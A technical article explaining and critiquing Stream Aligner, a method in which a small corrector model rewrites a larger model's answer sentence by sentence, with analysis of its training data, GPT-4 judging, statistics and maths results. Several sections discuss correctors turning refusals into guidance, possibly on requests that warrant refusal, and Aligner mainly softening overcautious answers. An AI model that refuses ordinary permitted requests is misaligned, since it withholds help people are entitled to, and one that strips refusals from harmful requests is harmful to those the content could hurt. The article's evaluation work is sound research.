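# Stream Aligner: correcting a language model's answer sentence by sentence

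## How Stream Aligner works and how it differs from Aligner

Stream Aligner is a method for correcting a large language model's answer while the model is still writing it. A second, much smaller model, the *corrector*, reads each new sentence and either copies it or rewrites it. The large model, called the *upstream model*, then continues from the corrected text. Its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout. Hantao Lou, Jiaming Ji, Kaile Wang and Yaodong Yang of Peking University published the method in January 2025 and presented it the same year at AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference. They report more helpful and less harmful answers, somewhat better mathematics, and a shorter wait for the user than with Aligner, the method they started from.

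Aligner dates from 2024 and comes from the same group. Its corrector waits for the complete answer and rewrites it once.

### Correcting a model instead of retraining it

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict how a text goes on. That alone does not make it answer questions well, or decline to help with a crime, so developers train it further. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning: developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights until the model gives those answers a high probability. In symbols, training minimizes

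$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the good answer, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as teaching format and laying the base for following instructions. Developers often go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model.

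All of these change the large model itself. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, object that fine-tuning can overwrite knowledge the model already has and takes a lot of data and computing. Outsiders cannot fine-tune proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, because the owners do not release the weights. A corrector avoids that last obstacle because it works on the upstream model's text and does not need access to its weights. The corrector still needs training, but it can be small, and one corrector can serve many upstream models.

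### Aligner: one rewrite of a finished answer

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the corrector in *Aligner* on triples of a question $x$, a language model's original answer $y_o$, and a corrected answer $y_c$. They collected answers to about 27,000 questions from several open models and ended up with about 50,000 triples. GPT-4, human annotators and the open model Llama2-70B-Chat wrote the corrections, following principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They left an answer unchanged if it already met the principles.

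The training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o, x)\right]$$

where $\mu_\phi$ is the corrector and $\phi$ its weights. This is supervised fine-tuning with one difference: the corrector's input contains the original answer as well as the question. In the code, Ji and colleagues change a single line, the template that assembles the input.

The loss has a justification in terms of the whole system. Let $\pi_\theta$ now stand for the upstream model. The pair of models together produces $y_c$ with probability

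$$\pi'(y_c\mid x)=\sum_{y}\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y,x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

a sum over every draft $y$ that the upstream model might have written. Every term is positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for the draft $y_o$ in the dataset. Taking negative logarithms turns this around: $-\log\pi'(y_c\mid x)$ is at most $-\log\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$. The second part does not depend on the corrector's weights. Training the corrector therefore pushes down an upper bound on the loss that supervised fine-tuning of the combined system would have, and it does so without any access to the upstream model's parameters. The bound may be loose, since it counts one draft out of the many that could have led to the same correction.

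A corrector often has to leave text unchanged, so Ji and colleagues start with a warm-up that trains the model to copy the original answer, and only then train it on real corrections. They tried warm-ups on 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data and found that warming up helped, but could not easily say how much was best. The idea comes from residual learning in image recognition, where a network learns the change to make to its input instead of producing the whole output from scratch.

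The savings in training grow with the size of the upstream model. By Ji and colleagues' count of training parameters, DPO on a 7B model (one with 7 billion parameters) takes 1.125 times the resources of training a 7B corrector, and RLHF takes 2.25 times. For a 70B model, the ratios are 11.25 and 22.5. They rise tenfold because the upstream model is ten times larger while the corrector stays the same size.

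The corrector also needs only one training run. Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2B, 7B and 13B parameters and put each one behind the same 11 upstream models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Beaver-7B, Alpaca-7B, three sizes of Vicuna and three of Llama2-Chat. They then had judges compare each corrected answer with the original.

The paper gives two figures for the 7B corrector's average gain in helpfulness, 68.9% in the abstract and conclusion and 21.9% in the results section. Each is a margin of wins over losses, averaged over the 11 upstream models, and the results table shows where both come from.

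| Test set | What the prompts are | Mean helpfulness gain, 7B corrector | Average it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Dialogue | messages from people in emotional states such as anger or loneliness | 82.5% | 68.9% |
| DialogSum | dialogues to summarize | 55.2% | 68.9% |
| BeaverTails | 700 prompts in 14 categories of harm | 27.6% | 21.9% |
| HarmfulQA | 700 harmful questions | 16.1% | 21.9% |

The mean of 82.5 and 55.2 is 68.85, and the mean of 27.6 and 16.1 is 21.85. GPT-4's row supports this. The conclusion gives a 17.0% gain for GPT-4 with the corrector, which matches the average of the empathy and summary columns (27.7 and 6.2). The results section gives 17.5%, which matches the average of the two safety sets (18.6 and 16.3). Harmlessness has only one average, 23.8%, from 21.2 and 26.4, so the 22.8% in the abstract of Ji and colleagues' NeurIPS paper looks like a misprint.

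So the larger number mostly reflects warmer replies to upset people and better summaries. Stream Aligner's helpfulness tests use safety prompts, so 21.9% is the fairer comparison, though that average includes some losses. On HarmfulQA, the 7B corrector made three of the 11 models less helpful: Vicuna-33B by 1.0%, Llama2-7B-Chat by 5.7% and Llama2-70B-Chat by 6.6%.

### Moving the correction inside the answer

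Ji and colleagues argue that a small corrector is enough because improving an existing answer is easier than writing one. That is plausible for tone and safety, but less so for a long calculation. Suppose the upstream model makes an error in the second line of a solution and builds ten more lines on it. A corrector that receives the finished text has to redo those ten lines by itself, with a fraction of the upstream model's ability. Aligner's results on MATH, a benchmark of high-school mathematics problems, are consistent with this. The 7B corrector improved Llama2-7B-Chat by 12.83%, but Llama2-70B-Chat by only 2.36% and GPT-4 by 0.11%.

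Aligner also makes the user wait until the upstream model has finished. In an appendix, Ji and colleagues suggested a "Segment Aligner" as future work, to run parts of the process in parallel. Stream Aligner splits the answer into segments but handles them one at a time.

The training examples have four parts where Aligner's had three:

- $q$, the user's question;
- $p$, the *prefix*, meaning the part of the answer already corrected and accepted;
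- $y^1$, the *suffix*, meaning the newest sentence from the upstream model, not yet corrected;
- $y^2$, the corrected version of that sentence.

The loss that Lou and colleagues minimize is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathcal{A}(y^2\mid y^1, q+p)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the corrector and $q+p$ is the question followed by the prefix. Set beside Aligner's loss, the form is the same. The corrector now has one sentence to produce, and it has the accepted part of the answer as context.

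Once trained, the corrector goes into a loop with the upstream model:

1. Start with an empty prefix.
2. The upstream model reads the question and the prefix and writes the next sentence, $y^1$.
3. The corrector reads the question, the prefix and $y^1$, and outputs $y^2$, which may be a copy or a rewrite.
4. Add $y^2$ to the end of the prefix and throw $y^1$ away.
5. Stop if $y^2$ is empty or the prefix has reached the maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 2.

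The final prefix is the answer. Steps 2 to 4 make up one *correction round*. Under this stopping rule, the corrector's output, not the upstream model's, determines when the answer ends. If the upstream model generates no more text but the corrector outputs another sentence, the loop repeats.

Lou and colleagues illustrate the loop with an algebra problem. Given that $a$ and $b$ are the roots of $x^2-4x+5=0$, find $a^3+a^4b^2+a^2b^4+b^3$. The upstream model begins by proposing Vieta's formulas, which give the sum and product of the roots from the coefficients, and the corrector copies that sentence. The next sentence states the formulas with the letters muddled, so that $a$ is both a root and a coefficient. Left to itself, the upstream model goes on to derive $a=b/2$ from the muddle and finishes at 10. The corrector instead restates the rule: for $x^2-px+q=0$, the roots satisfy $a+b=p$ and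 $ab=q$. The answer now continues with a correct factorization,

$$(a+b)(a^2-ab+b^2)+a^2b^2(a^2+b^2),$$

and since $a+b=4$ and $ab=5$, this comes to $4+150=154$, the right result. The rewritten sentence contained neither the factorization nor the arithmetic. It only put the right formulas in front of the model that was going to use them.

### Distribution induction

Lou and colleagues call this effect *distribution induction*: steering the upstream model's next sentences by changing the text it continues from. The probabilities make clear what is going on. Write the corrected sentences as $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T$, with $s_T$ the empty sentence that ends the answer, and write $s_{<t}$ for the prefix before sentence $t$. Leaving the length limit aside, the loop produces an answer with probability

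$$P(s_1,\dots,s_T\mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{y}\mathcal{A}(s_t\mid y,\,q,\,s_{<t})\;\pi(y\mid q,\,s_{<t}).$$

Each factor in the product has the same form as Aligner's formula, with a sum over the sentences $y$ that the upstream model $\pi$ might have offered at that point. In Aligner, $\pi$ appears once and depends only on the question, so the corrector cannot affect it. In Stream Aligner, $\pi$ appears in every factor and, from the second sentence on, also depends on $s_{<t}$, the corrector's output so far. Rewriting sentence 2 therefore changes the probabilities for all later sentences, even though the upstream model's weights do not change.

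Other methods steer a model during generation by changing its scores for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Proxy-tuning, one of the methods Lou and colleagues compare with their own, calculates the difference between the scores of a small tuned model and its untuned version, then adds it to the large model's scores, so it requires access to those scores. Stream Aligner needs only text, but the upstream model must accept a partly written, edited answer and continue from it, which Aligner does not require.

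One weakness of Stream Aligner is that the loop never revises the prefix. If the corrector lets a false statement through in sentence 2, every later factor in the product is conditioned on it, for both the upstream model and the corrector. Aligner's corrector receives the whole answer, so it can fix an early sentence using a contradiction that appears only at the end. Stream Aligner's gain over Aligner should therefore depend on whether errors can be recognized in the sentence where they occur. Errors in algebra often can, but an argument that is flawed because it omits something may have no single bad sentence to rewrite.

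### What the corrector learned from

For general questions, Lou and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. They drew 20,000 entries from its helpful part, 10,000 from its harmless part and 10,000 from its red-team part, where people tried to provoke bad behavior. The sampling favored longer prompts, and removing duplicates left 22,495. For mathematics, they used 3,504 training questions from MATH, all from the three lowest of its five difficulty levels.

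Five upstream models wrote the original sentences: Alpaca-7B, Llama2-Chat in 7B and 70B, and Llama3-Instruct in 8B and 70B. Three strong models (GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat) then acted as annotators and revised each sentence. Their instructions amounted to "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good." Because the annotators kept good sentences, the data includes examples of copying. They could also change neutral sentences that had nothing wrong with them. In one published example, someone asks about thoughts of running a person over as in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In the original sentence, the upstream model declines to encourage anything harmful or illegal. In the revised sentence, the annotator treats the thought as serious and recommends professional help for anyone struggling with violent impulses.

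No person wrote these corrections, whereas human annotators wrote about 27% of the corrections for Aligner. The corrector learned directly how three language models apply a short rule, although Lou and colleagues describe it as learning human preferences.

The corrector's prefixes also differ between training and use. Lou and colleagues built the training data with the same loop but put a strong annotator model in the corrector's place, so the training prefixes should mostly consist of sentences that such a model had approved. In use, the prefix consists of the small corrector's own sentences, which are probably worse, so the corrector would have had little training in recovering from its own mistakes.

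The data are public on Hugging Face, where the account htlou offers them as *stream-aligner*, with one file of 79.3 megabytes for the general questions and one of 110 megabytes for mathematics. There are few mathematics questions, but they average roughly 31 kilobytes each, compared with roughly 3.5 for each general prompt, presumably because a worked solution runs to many sentences and each sentence becomes a separate example with its prefix repeated.

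Lou and colleagues trained the 2B corrector from Gemma1.1-2B, a small open model from Google, and the 8B corrector from Meta's Llama3-8B. They trained both for three passes over the data.

One of the published mathematics examples repays working through. The question is what remainder the base-12 number 1531 leaves on division by 8. The prefix, already accepted, proposes converting the number to base 10 by multiplying each digit by the right power of 12. The upstream model's next sentence sets up the sum correctly and then gets it wrong, arriving at 2989. The correction writes out every term:

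$$1\cdot 1728+5\cdot 144+3\cdot 12+1=1728+720+36+1=2485.$$

This pair comes from the training set, so an annotator wrote the 2485, and the corrector learned to produce sentences like it. The annotator's number is the correct conversion. But the upstream model's 2989 is too large by 504, which is $63\times 8$, so both numbers leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. The upstream model would still have given the right answer if it had divided 2989 correctly. The training loss rewards this correction as much as one that fixes a wrong final answer, but a test that marks only final answers would show no improvement.

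## Helpfulness and harmlessness as judged by GPT-4

Helpfulness and harmlessness have no answer key, so Lou and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between two answers to each test prompt, one from Llama2-70B-chat alone and one from the same model with the 2B corrector in the loop. Llama2-70B-chat is a 2023 model that Meta had already trained for safety. It was also one of the five models whose sentences the corrector learned to rewrite, so the test does not measure how the corrector would do with an unfamiliar model. This test used only one upstream model, whereas Ji and colleagues tried Aligner with 11.

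The source of the 700 test prompts is unclear. Lou and colleagues name BeaverTails in the main text, but in the appendix they describe drawing 700 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset from the same group, and removing any that also occur in the training data. The BeaverTails evaluation set also has 700 prompts, so the count is consistent with either source.

GPT-4 judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with different instructions for each. Lou and colleagues then calculated a *net win rate*:

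$$\omega=\frac{N_w-N_l}{N_w+N_l+N_e}\times 100\%$$

where $N_w$, $N_l$ and $N_e$ are the numbers of wins, losses and draws for the corrected answers. If the corrected answer wins 50 comparisons out of 100, loses 30 and draws 20, the net win rate is +20%. The scale runs from −100% to +100%, and zero means that wins and losses balance.

If there were no draws, an "improvement of 76.1%" on this scale would mean that the corrected answer won 88% of the comparisons and lost 12%. The size of each win does not affect the figure, so it does not mean that the answers became 76.1% more helpful.

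### Results round by round

Lou and colleagues scored the answers after different numbers of correction rounds. These are the net win rates for the standard loop, which they call the "direct" strategy.

| Round | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +46.9 | −30.6 |
| 1 | +63.2 | −29.2 |
| 2 | +70.9 | −32.7 |
| 3 | +76.1 | +9.7 |
| 4 | +73.4 | −23.1 |
| 5 | +62.7 | −13.0 |
| 6 | +51.0 | −12.0 |
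| 7 | +41.2 | +36.0 |
| 8 | +27.9 | +20.0 |
| 9 | +17.5 | +25.0 |
| 10 | +9.9 | +22.2 |

The table explains why the paper's two abstracts report different gains in helpfulness. The abstract on AAAI's website gives 76.1%, while the one in the conference PDF gives 41.2%. Both give 36.0% for harmlessness. The PDF's figures both come from round 7, which has the best harmlessness. The website combines that round's harmlessness with the helpfulness from round 3, where harmlessness rose only 9.7%, so no round achieved both of the website's figures. The PDF's abstract is wrong to call 41.2% the "maximum", since the body of the same paper gives 76.1%. Readers of the conference version cannot easily resolve the discrepancy, because only the preprint has the table.

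Harmlessness is negative in six of the first seven rows, meaning GPT-4 more often picked the corrected answer as the more harmful of the two. By the time harmlessness is reliably positive, helpfulness has lost almost half its peak value, and it keeps falling.

The preprint's table also has a column for complete answers, which gives scores for Aligner but is blank for Stream Aligner. The scores for the numbered rounds appear to be for answers cut off at that point, since Lou and colleagues mention that the output is still short in the early rounds. If so, the 76.1% is for answers of three or four sentences, and there is no score for the answer a user would get if the loop ran until it stopped.

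Lou and colleagues attribute the decline in helpfulness to answers becoming too long as the rounds go on. This fits their instructions to GPT-4, which told it to watch for verbose and redundant answers. They attribute the swings in harmlessness to unstable evaluation, and expect a general rise because the corrector's sentences are mostly safe and each round adds another. They also write that both scores converge over many rounds. Harmlessness does stay between 20% and 25% from round 8 on, but helpfulness dropped 10.4 points in round 9 and another 7.6 in round 10, so it had not converged by then.

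In a variant called "continue", the corrector writes the rest of the answer alone after a set number of rounds. When it took over after one round, the variant scored +40.5% for helpfulness and +10.0% for harmlessness. A 2B model had written most of the answer, yet GPT-4 still preferred it to the work of a model 35 times larger. This casts doubt on the idea that the gains come from drawing out what the upstream model knows, because on these prompts GPT-4 seems to have rewarded something that a very small model can supply by itself.

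### From refusal to guidance

A likely candidate is willingness to respond. In one of the published training examples, someone asks for advice on masturbation. The upstream model recommends educational resources, then in its next sentence declines to provide explicit or inappropriate content. The annotator replaces that sentence with a suggestion to look for resources on sexual health and safe self-exploration. The *Grand Theft Auto* example follows the same pattern.

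A corrector that learns from such pairs will tend to replace refusals with guidance. GPT-4 is told to disregard safety when it judges helpfulness, so a bare refusal is easy to outscore. Ji and colleagues had seen this with Aligner. They wrote that its main benefit for safety-trained models was making overly cautious answers more helpful.

In both training examples, the rewrite is arguably more helpful and less harmful. But test prompts in a safety dataset include requests that a model should refuse, and rewriting answers to those in the same way could make them both more helpful and more harmful. The results for rounds 0 to 2 seem to fit this pattern, with high helpfulness from the start and harmlessness around −30%.

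### The jump in harmlessness

Harmlessness rises from −12.0% to +36.0% between rounds 6 and 7, although each answer can have gained at most one sentence. On 700 prompts, this 48-point change would require at least 168 answers to go from losing to winning, or more if some only went from a loss to a draw or from a draw to a win.

Sampling error on 700 prompts is far too small to explain this. Count each win as +1, each draw as 0 and each loss as −1. The variance of a single comparison is then at most 1, so the standard error of the average is at most

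$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{700}}\approx 0.038,$$

or 3.8 points. For the difference between two independent rounds, it is about 5 points. The jump is more than nine times that.

The number of comparisons may have been much smaller than 700. With exactly 700, the net win rate moves in steps of one-seventh of a point, so when rounded to one decimal place it never ends in .2, .5 or .8. Five of the 22 figures in the table do (63.2, 41.2, 17.5, −29.2 and 22.2). A few missing verdicts could cause this, but the harmlessness figures also look like fractions with small denominators: −12.0% is −3/25, 36.0% is 9/25, −23.1% is −3/13 and 22.2% is 2/9. In the "continue" variant, all ten harmlessness figures from rounds 1 to 10 match a fraction with a denominator of 29 or less. Only about 27% of one-decimal percentages do, so ten out of ten would be very unlikely by chance. The helpfulness figures show no such pattern.

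This indirect evidence suggests that each harmlessness score is based on a few dozen comparisons. With 25, the standard error could be as large as 20 points, and a 48-point jump between two rounds would not be unusual. The headline +36.0% would then have a 95% margin of error of about 37 points, so the interval would include zero. The negative scores in the early rounds would be just as uncertain.

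Lou and colleagues might have so few comparisons because they left out draws, contrary to their formula. Draws should be common here, because Llama2-70B-chat is usually safe already. If 25 of 700 pairs had a winner and the rest were draws, nine more wins than losses would be a net win rate of 1.3%, not 36.0%. The paper does not give the counts of wins, losses and draws needed to check this.

### The comparison with Aligner

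In the same table, Lou and colleagues give Aligner one pair of scores with Llama2-70B-chat, 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues had published the same figures for their 2B corrector with the same upstream model, but on a different test set, HarmfulQA. On BeaverTails, they reported 17.8% and 5.5%.

Lou and colleagues describe re-running Aligner for mathematics but don't mention doing so for these questions. The match could be a coincidence. If they reused Ji and colleagues' figures, the two methods were tested on different prompts and judged differently, because Ji and colleagues had human annotators check GPT-4's verdicts. The gap between the scores would then reflect differences in prompts and judging as well as in method.

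Using the BeaverTails figures would change little, because Stream Aligner beats Aligner on both helpfulness and harmlessness in the same three of the 11 rounds (3, 7 and 8) with either pair of Aligner scores. Its helpfulness is below 21.3% in rounds 9 and 10. The gap in round 9 is within sampling error, but the gap in round 10 probably is not. If the intended test set was PKU-SafeRLHF, neither pair of Aligner scores is a proper baseline.

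In their introduction, Lou and colleagues instead compare their results with Aligner-7B and call theirs significantly higher. The larger Aligner is easier to beat here, since Ji and colleagues reported only 5.2% for helpfulness and 2.4% for harmlessness when they used it to correct Llama2-70B-chat's answers on BeaverTails.

### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4's instructions conflict on draws. GPT-4 must return "Equal" when two answers are equally good, but must also "make as many determinations as possible that they are not equal." For helpfulness, it must also follow a detailed reasoning process but may not output it. Ji and colleagues used nearly the same wording, including the conflict about draws, but let GPT-4 write out its reasoning.

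Discouraging draws doesn't change the net win rate on average if GPT-4 chooses at random between equally good answers, but it does if GPT-4 tends to choose one side. For example, if 400 of the 700 pairs were really equal and GPT-4 chose the corrected answer in 60% of them, that alone would add 11.4 points to the net win rate, which is more than the whole harmlessness gain in round 3.

Language models can pick a winner even when they see little difference between two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. When the same models scored each answer separately, the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10. Random reversals like these mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so they are a smaller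 concern for Stream Aligner than a consistent bias would be.

One such bias is toward whichever answer comes first, or second, in the judge's input. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, but Lou and colleagues do not report doing so. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured the effect on safety judgements with 11 judge models. Swapping the order moved win rates by 4 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 15 for GPT-4o and 29 for Claude 3 Haiku. An effect that size could not produce a helpfulness score of 76.1%, but it could account for much of the 9.9% in round 10. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that position bias is greatest when two answers are close in quality, as two safe answers usually are.

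We can't correct for position bias afterwards by assuming a direction, because the direction varies even for the same model. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite for that model on summaries, where it chose the second answer in both orders in 273 of the 329 cases of position bias. Some newer judges still have the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases and chose the second answer in 794 of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 and was much more balanced.

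Another bias may have worked against Stream Aligner. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took answers to unsafe prompts and added an apologetic refusal at the start, leaving the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. GPT-4 Turbo judged the version with the apology safer almost every time, for a net win rate of 97%. In a more realistic test, with answers from two different models, adding the apology to one side moved the win rate by 15 points. A corrector that removes refusals also removes phrases that raise GPT-4's safety judgments. Some of the negative harmlessness scores could therefore reflect missing apologies rather than more dangerous content, though a 15-point effect would not fully explain a score of −30%.

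The same experiments only modestly support the verbosity explanation. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reworded answers to be longer without changing their meaning, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the shorter version by a net 25%, but this preference almost disappeared in the comparison between different models. However, those experiments tested safety judgements, whereas Lou and colleagues told GPT-4 to look for verbosity when it judged helpfulness.

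GPT-4 also helped train the corrector, as one of the three annotator models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the same model writes the training data and judges the result. They trained copies of two small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge these students against each other. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, each judge's win rate for its own student was on average 24% to 28% higher, in relative terms, than the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the effect almost disappeared. The bias was greatest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that these students learn superficial features such as format more readily than deeper ones.

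A 2B corrector that learned partly from GPT-4's rewrites is the kind of student they describe. Aligner also used GPT-4 for both training and testing, but people wrote some of the corrections and checked the verdicts. Lou and colleagues used no human raters and no second judge, so there is no way to tell how much of the helpfulness score comes from the answers resembling GPT-4's own style.

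## Accuracy in mathematics and activity inside the corrector

Most mathematics questions have one right answer, so Lou and colleagues could measure accuracy instead of preference. They used MATH, the benchmark that also supplied the corrector's training questions. *MATH Level 5*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes MATH as 12,500 competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing. Lou and colleagues drew 700 of the test questions at random, apparently only from the three easiest of the five difficulty levels.

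GPT-4 received the question, the known answer and the system's response, and marked the response true or false. It was instructed to compare the answers without reasoning any further. This is much easier than choosing the more helpful of two replies, though a strict marker might still reject an equivalent form, such as 2.5 for 5/2.

### Gains by size of corrector

Lou and colleagues label the baselines in a chart. The last column below adds each gain to the baseline.

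| Upstream model | Corrector | Baseline | Gain (points) | Accuracy with corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2B | 13.75% | 6.1 | about 19.9% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 8B | 13.75% | 11.3 | about 25.1% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 8B | 47.14% | 3.5 | about 50.6% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B, 15 rounds | 47.14% | 3.6 | about 50.7% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B, 20 rounds | 47.14% | 4.1 | about 51.2% |

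A 0.5B corrector also helped the 8B model, but the text gives no number for the improvement. It mentions a maximum "win rate" of 19.0% in mathematics. No gain in the paper is that large, so this is probably an accuracy, perhaps that of the 8B model with the 2B corrector.

Accuracy rises with the number of correction rounds, which Lou and colleagues take as a sign that more correction improves reasoning. But much of the rise probably comes from the answers being more complete in later rounds. If they are again cut off at the round being scored, few solutions will have reached a result after three sentences. That would explain why the corrected answers start out less accurate than the upstream model's own and overtake them only after several rounds. Gains after that point are better evidence that correction improves reasoning, but accuracy with the 70B corrector rose by only half a point between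 rounds 15 and 20, which is three or four questions.

### Comparisons with other methods

Lou and colleagues also retrained Llama3-8B-Instruct on the same prompts. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised it by 0.3, while Stream Aligner raised it by 5.8. The first two changes amount to a handful of questions, so retraining had no measurable effect. This counts in Stream Aligner's favor, but Lou and colleagues do not give the training settings for either retrained model. The retrained models also answered alone, while Stream Aligner used a second model to correct the answers. A fairer baseline would use the same extra computing, for instance by answering each question several times and keeping the most common result.

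The tests with Llama3-70B-Instruct compared Stream Aligner with Aligner and proxy-tuning, which adjusts the large model's next-token scores. Each method used an extra model of 2B, 8B or 70B parameters. Stream Aligner had the largest gain at every size, and its 2B corrector did about as well as a 70B Aligner. But the chart of these results only goes up to 4 points, so no two methods can differ by more than about 28 questions out of 700. It is also unclear which model was the smallest one. Lou and colleagues call it Llama3.2-2B-Instruct, but the Llama 3.2 series has 1B and 3B text models and no 2B, and their 2B corrector comes from Gemma.

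### Sampling error

The 70B model's baseline of 47.14% is 330 right answers out of 700, and a gain of 3.5 points is 24 or 25 more. If the runs with and without the corrector were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4714\times 0.5286}{700}+\frac{0.5064\times 0.4936}{700}}\approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 points. The gain is then about 1.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +8.7 points. On this reckoning, it could easily be chance.

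The runs are not independent, however, because both used the same questions. Some questions are so easy that both systems get them right, and some so hard that both fail. These say nothing about which system is better, but the formula above counts them as noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing two models question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the corrected system gets right and $c$ the number that only the upstream model alone gets right. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

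$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the corrector fixes 40 wrong answers and spoils 15 right ones, the gain is 3.6 points with a standard error of about 1.1, which would be convincing. If it fixes 120 and spoils 95, the gain is the same, but the standard error is 2.1, which is too large for the gain to be convincing. The gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than about 163 answers change between right and wrong. Treating the runs as independent amounts to assuming that about 350 change, which is probably too many for a corrector that often copies. Lou and colleagues give only the totals, so readers cannot run the paired test from the paper.

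Repeated runs would also help, because the corrector chose its words partly at random and a second run would produce different answers and a slightly different score. Lou and colleagues do not report a second run. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging several answers per question can cut the uncertainty of a paired comparison to between a quarter and a half of its original size.

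The gains for the 8B model are much harder to explain by chance. Even with the cautious formula, the 11.3-point gain is more than five standard errors and the 6.1-point gain is about three. The problem with these gains is the baseline they are measured against.

### A low starting point

The 8B model's baseline is less than half the score its developer, Meta, reports. Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), which also covers the earlier Llama 3 models, gives Llama3-8B-Instruct 29.1% on MATH and Llama3-70B-Instruct 51.0%. That test was zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples, but the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. With four worked examples in the prompt, Meta found almost the same scores, 30.0% and 50.4%. Lou and colleagues also describe their baselines as zero-shot, but they don't give the prompt they used.

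If their questions come from the three easiest levels, their baselines should be higher than Meta's figures, not lower. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* gives that model 23% on level 5, which has 1,324 of the 5,000 test questions. Assuming that Meta's 51.0% covers the whole test set, the model's accuracy on levels 1 to 4 would be roughly

$$\frac{0.51\times 5000-0.23\times 1324}{3676}\approx 61\%,$$

and it should do better still on levels 1 to 3. The two scores come from different prompts, so this is only a rough guide, but it puts the 47.14% at least 14 points too low.

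The settings for generating text are one possible cause. The corrector ran with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. If the upstream models ran with the same penalty, they would have made more mistakes in algebra, because each line of a derivation repeats most of the symbols in the line before. The models may also have answered without showing their working. The 8B baseline of 13.75% can't be based on 700 answers, because that would mean 96.25 correct ones. Two missing verdicts could explain the figure, since 96 out of 698 rounds to 13.75%.

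The 8B model with its 8B corrector reaches about 25%, still below the 29.1% that Meta reports for the 8B model alone. The 70B model with an 8B corrector reaches 50.6%, against Meta's 51.0% for the 70B model alone. The corrector may therefore be recovering accuracy that the upstream model would have reached alone with a better prompt, such as one that gets it to write out its steps. The corrector has not been tested on a well-prompted model.

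These models are also old. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 that July, six months before Lou and colleagues published. The Meta card lists scores of 51.9% and 68.0% for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, up 22.8 and 17.0 points from their predecessors. MATH no longer separates the best models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 of the questions, lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's highest listed score on level 5 alone is 98%. A model with 96.4% accuracy would miss about 25 questions out of 700, so to gain 3.5 points, a corrector would have to fix nearly all of them without spoiling any correct answers.

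The answers have grown longer too. Vals AI mentions a problem on which DeepSeek R1 wrote more than 26,000 characters. Correcting such an answer sentence by sentence could take hundreds of rounds, far more than the 15 or 20 in these experiments.

### Whose knowledge is it?

Lou and colleagues argue that most of the ability behind these gains must come from the upstream model, with the corrector only drawing it out, because correctors of different sizes bring similar improvements despite differing greatly in ability. They call this ability latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on how to elicit such knowledge from a model. On this view, a 70B model can solve many of the problems it gets wrong once one bad sentence is repaired. The Vieta example, where the corrector fixed the formulas and the upstream model solved the rest of the problem, fits this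 view well.

The gains fit less well. With the 8B upstream model, the 8B corrector gained nearly twice as much as the 2B one. The gains are close only with the 70B upstream model, where those of the 8B and 70B correctors differ by 0.1 points, less than one question. Both of those gains may be partly due to chance. The 70B corrector may also have had little to add because it started from Llama3-70B-Instruct, the same model it was correcting and one of the three annotators.

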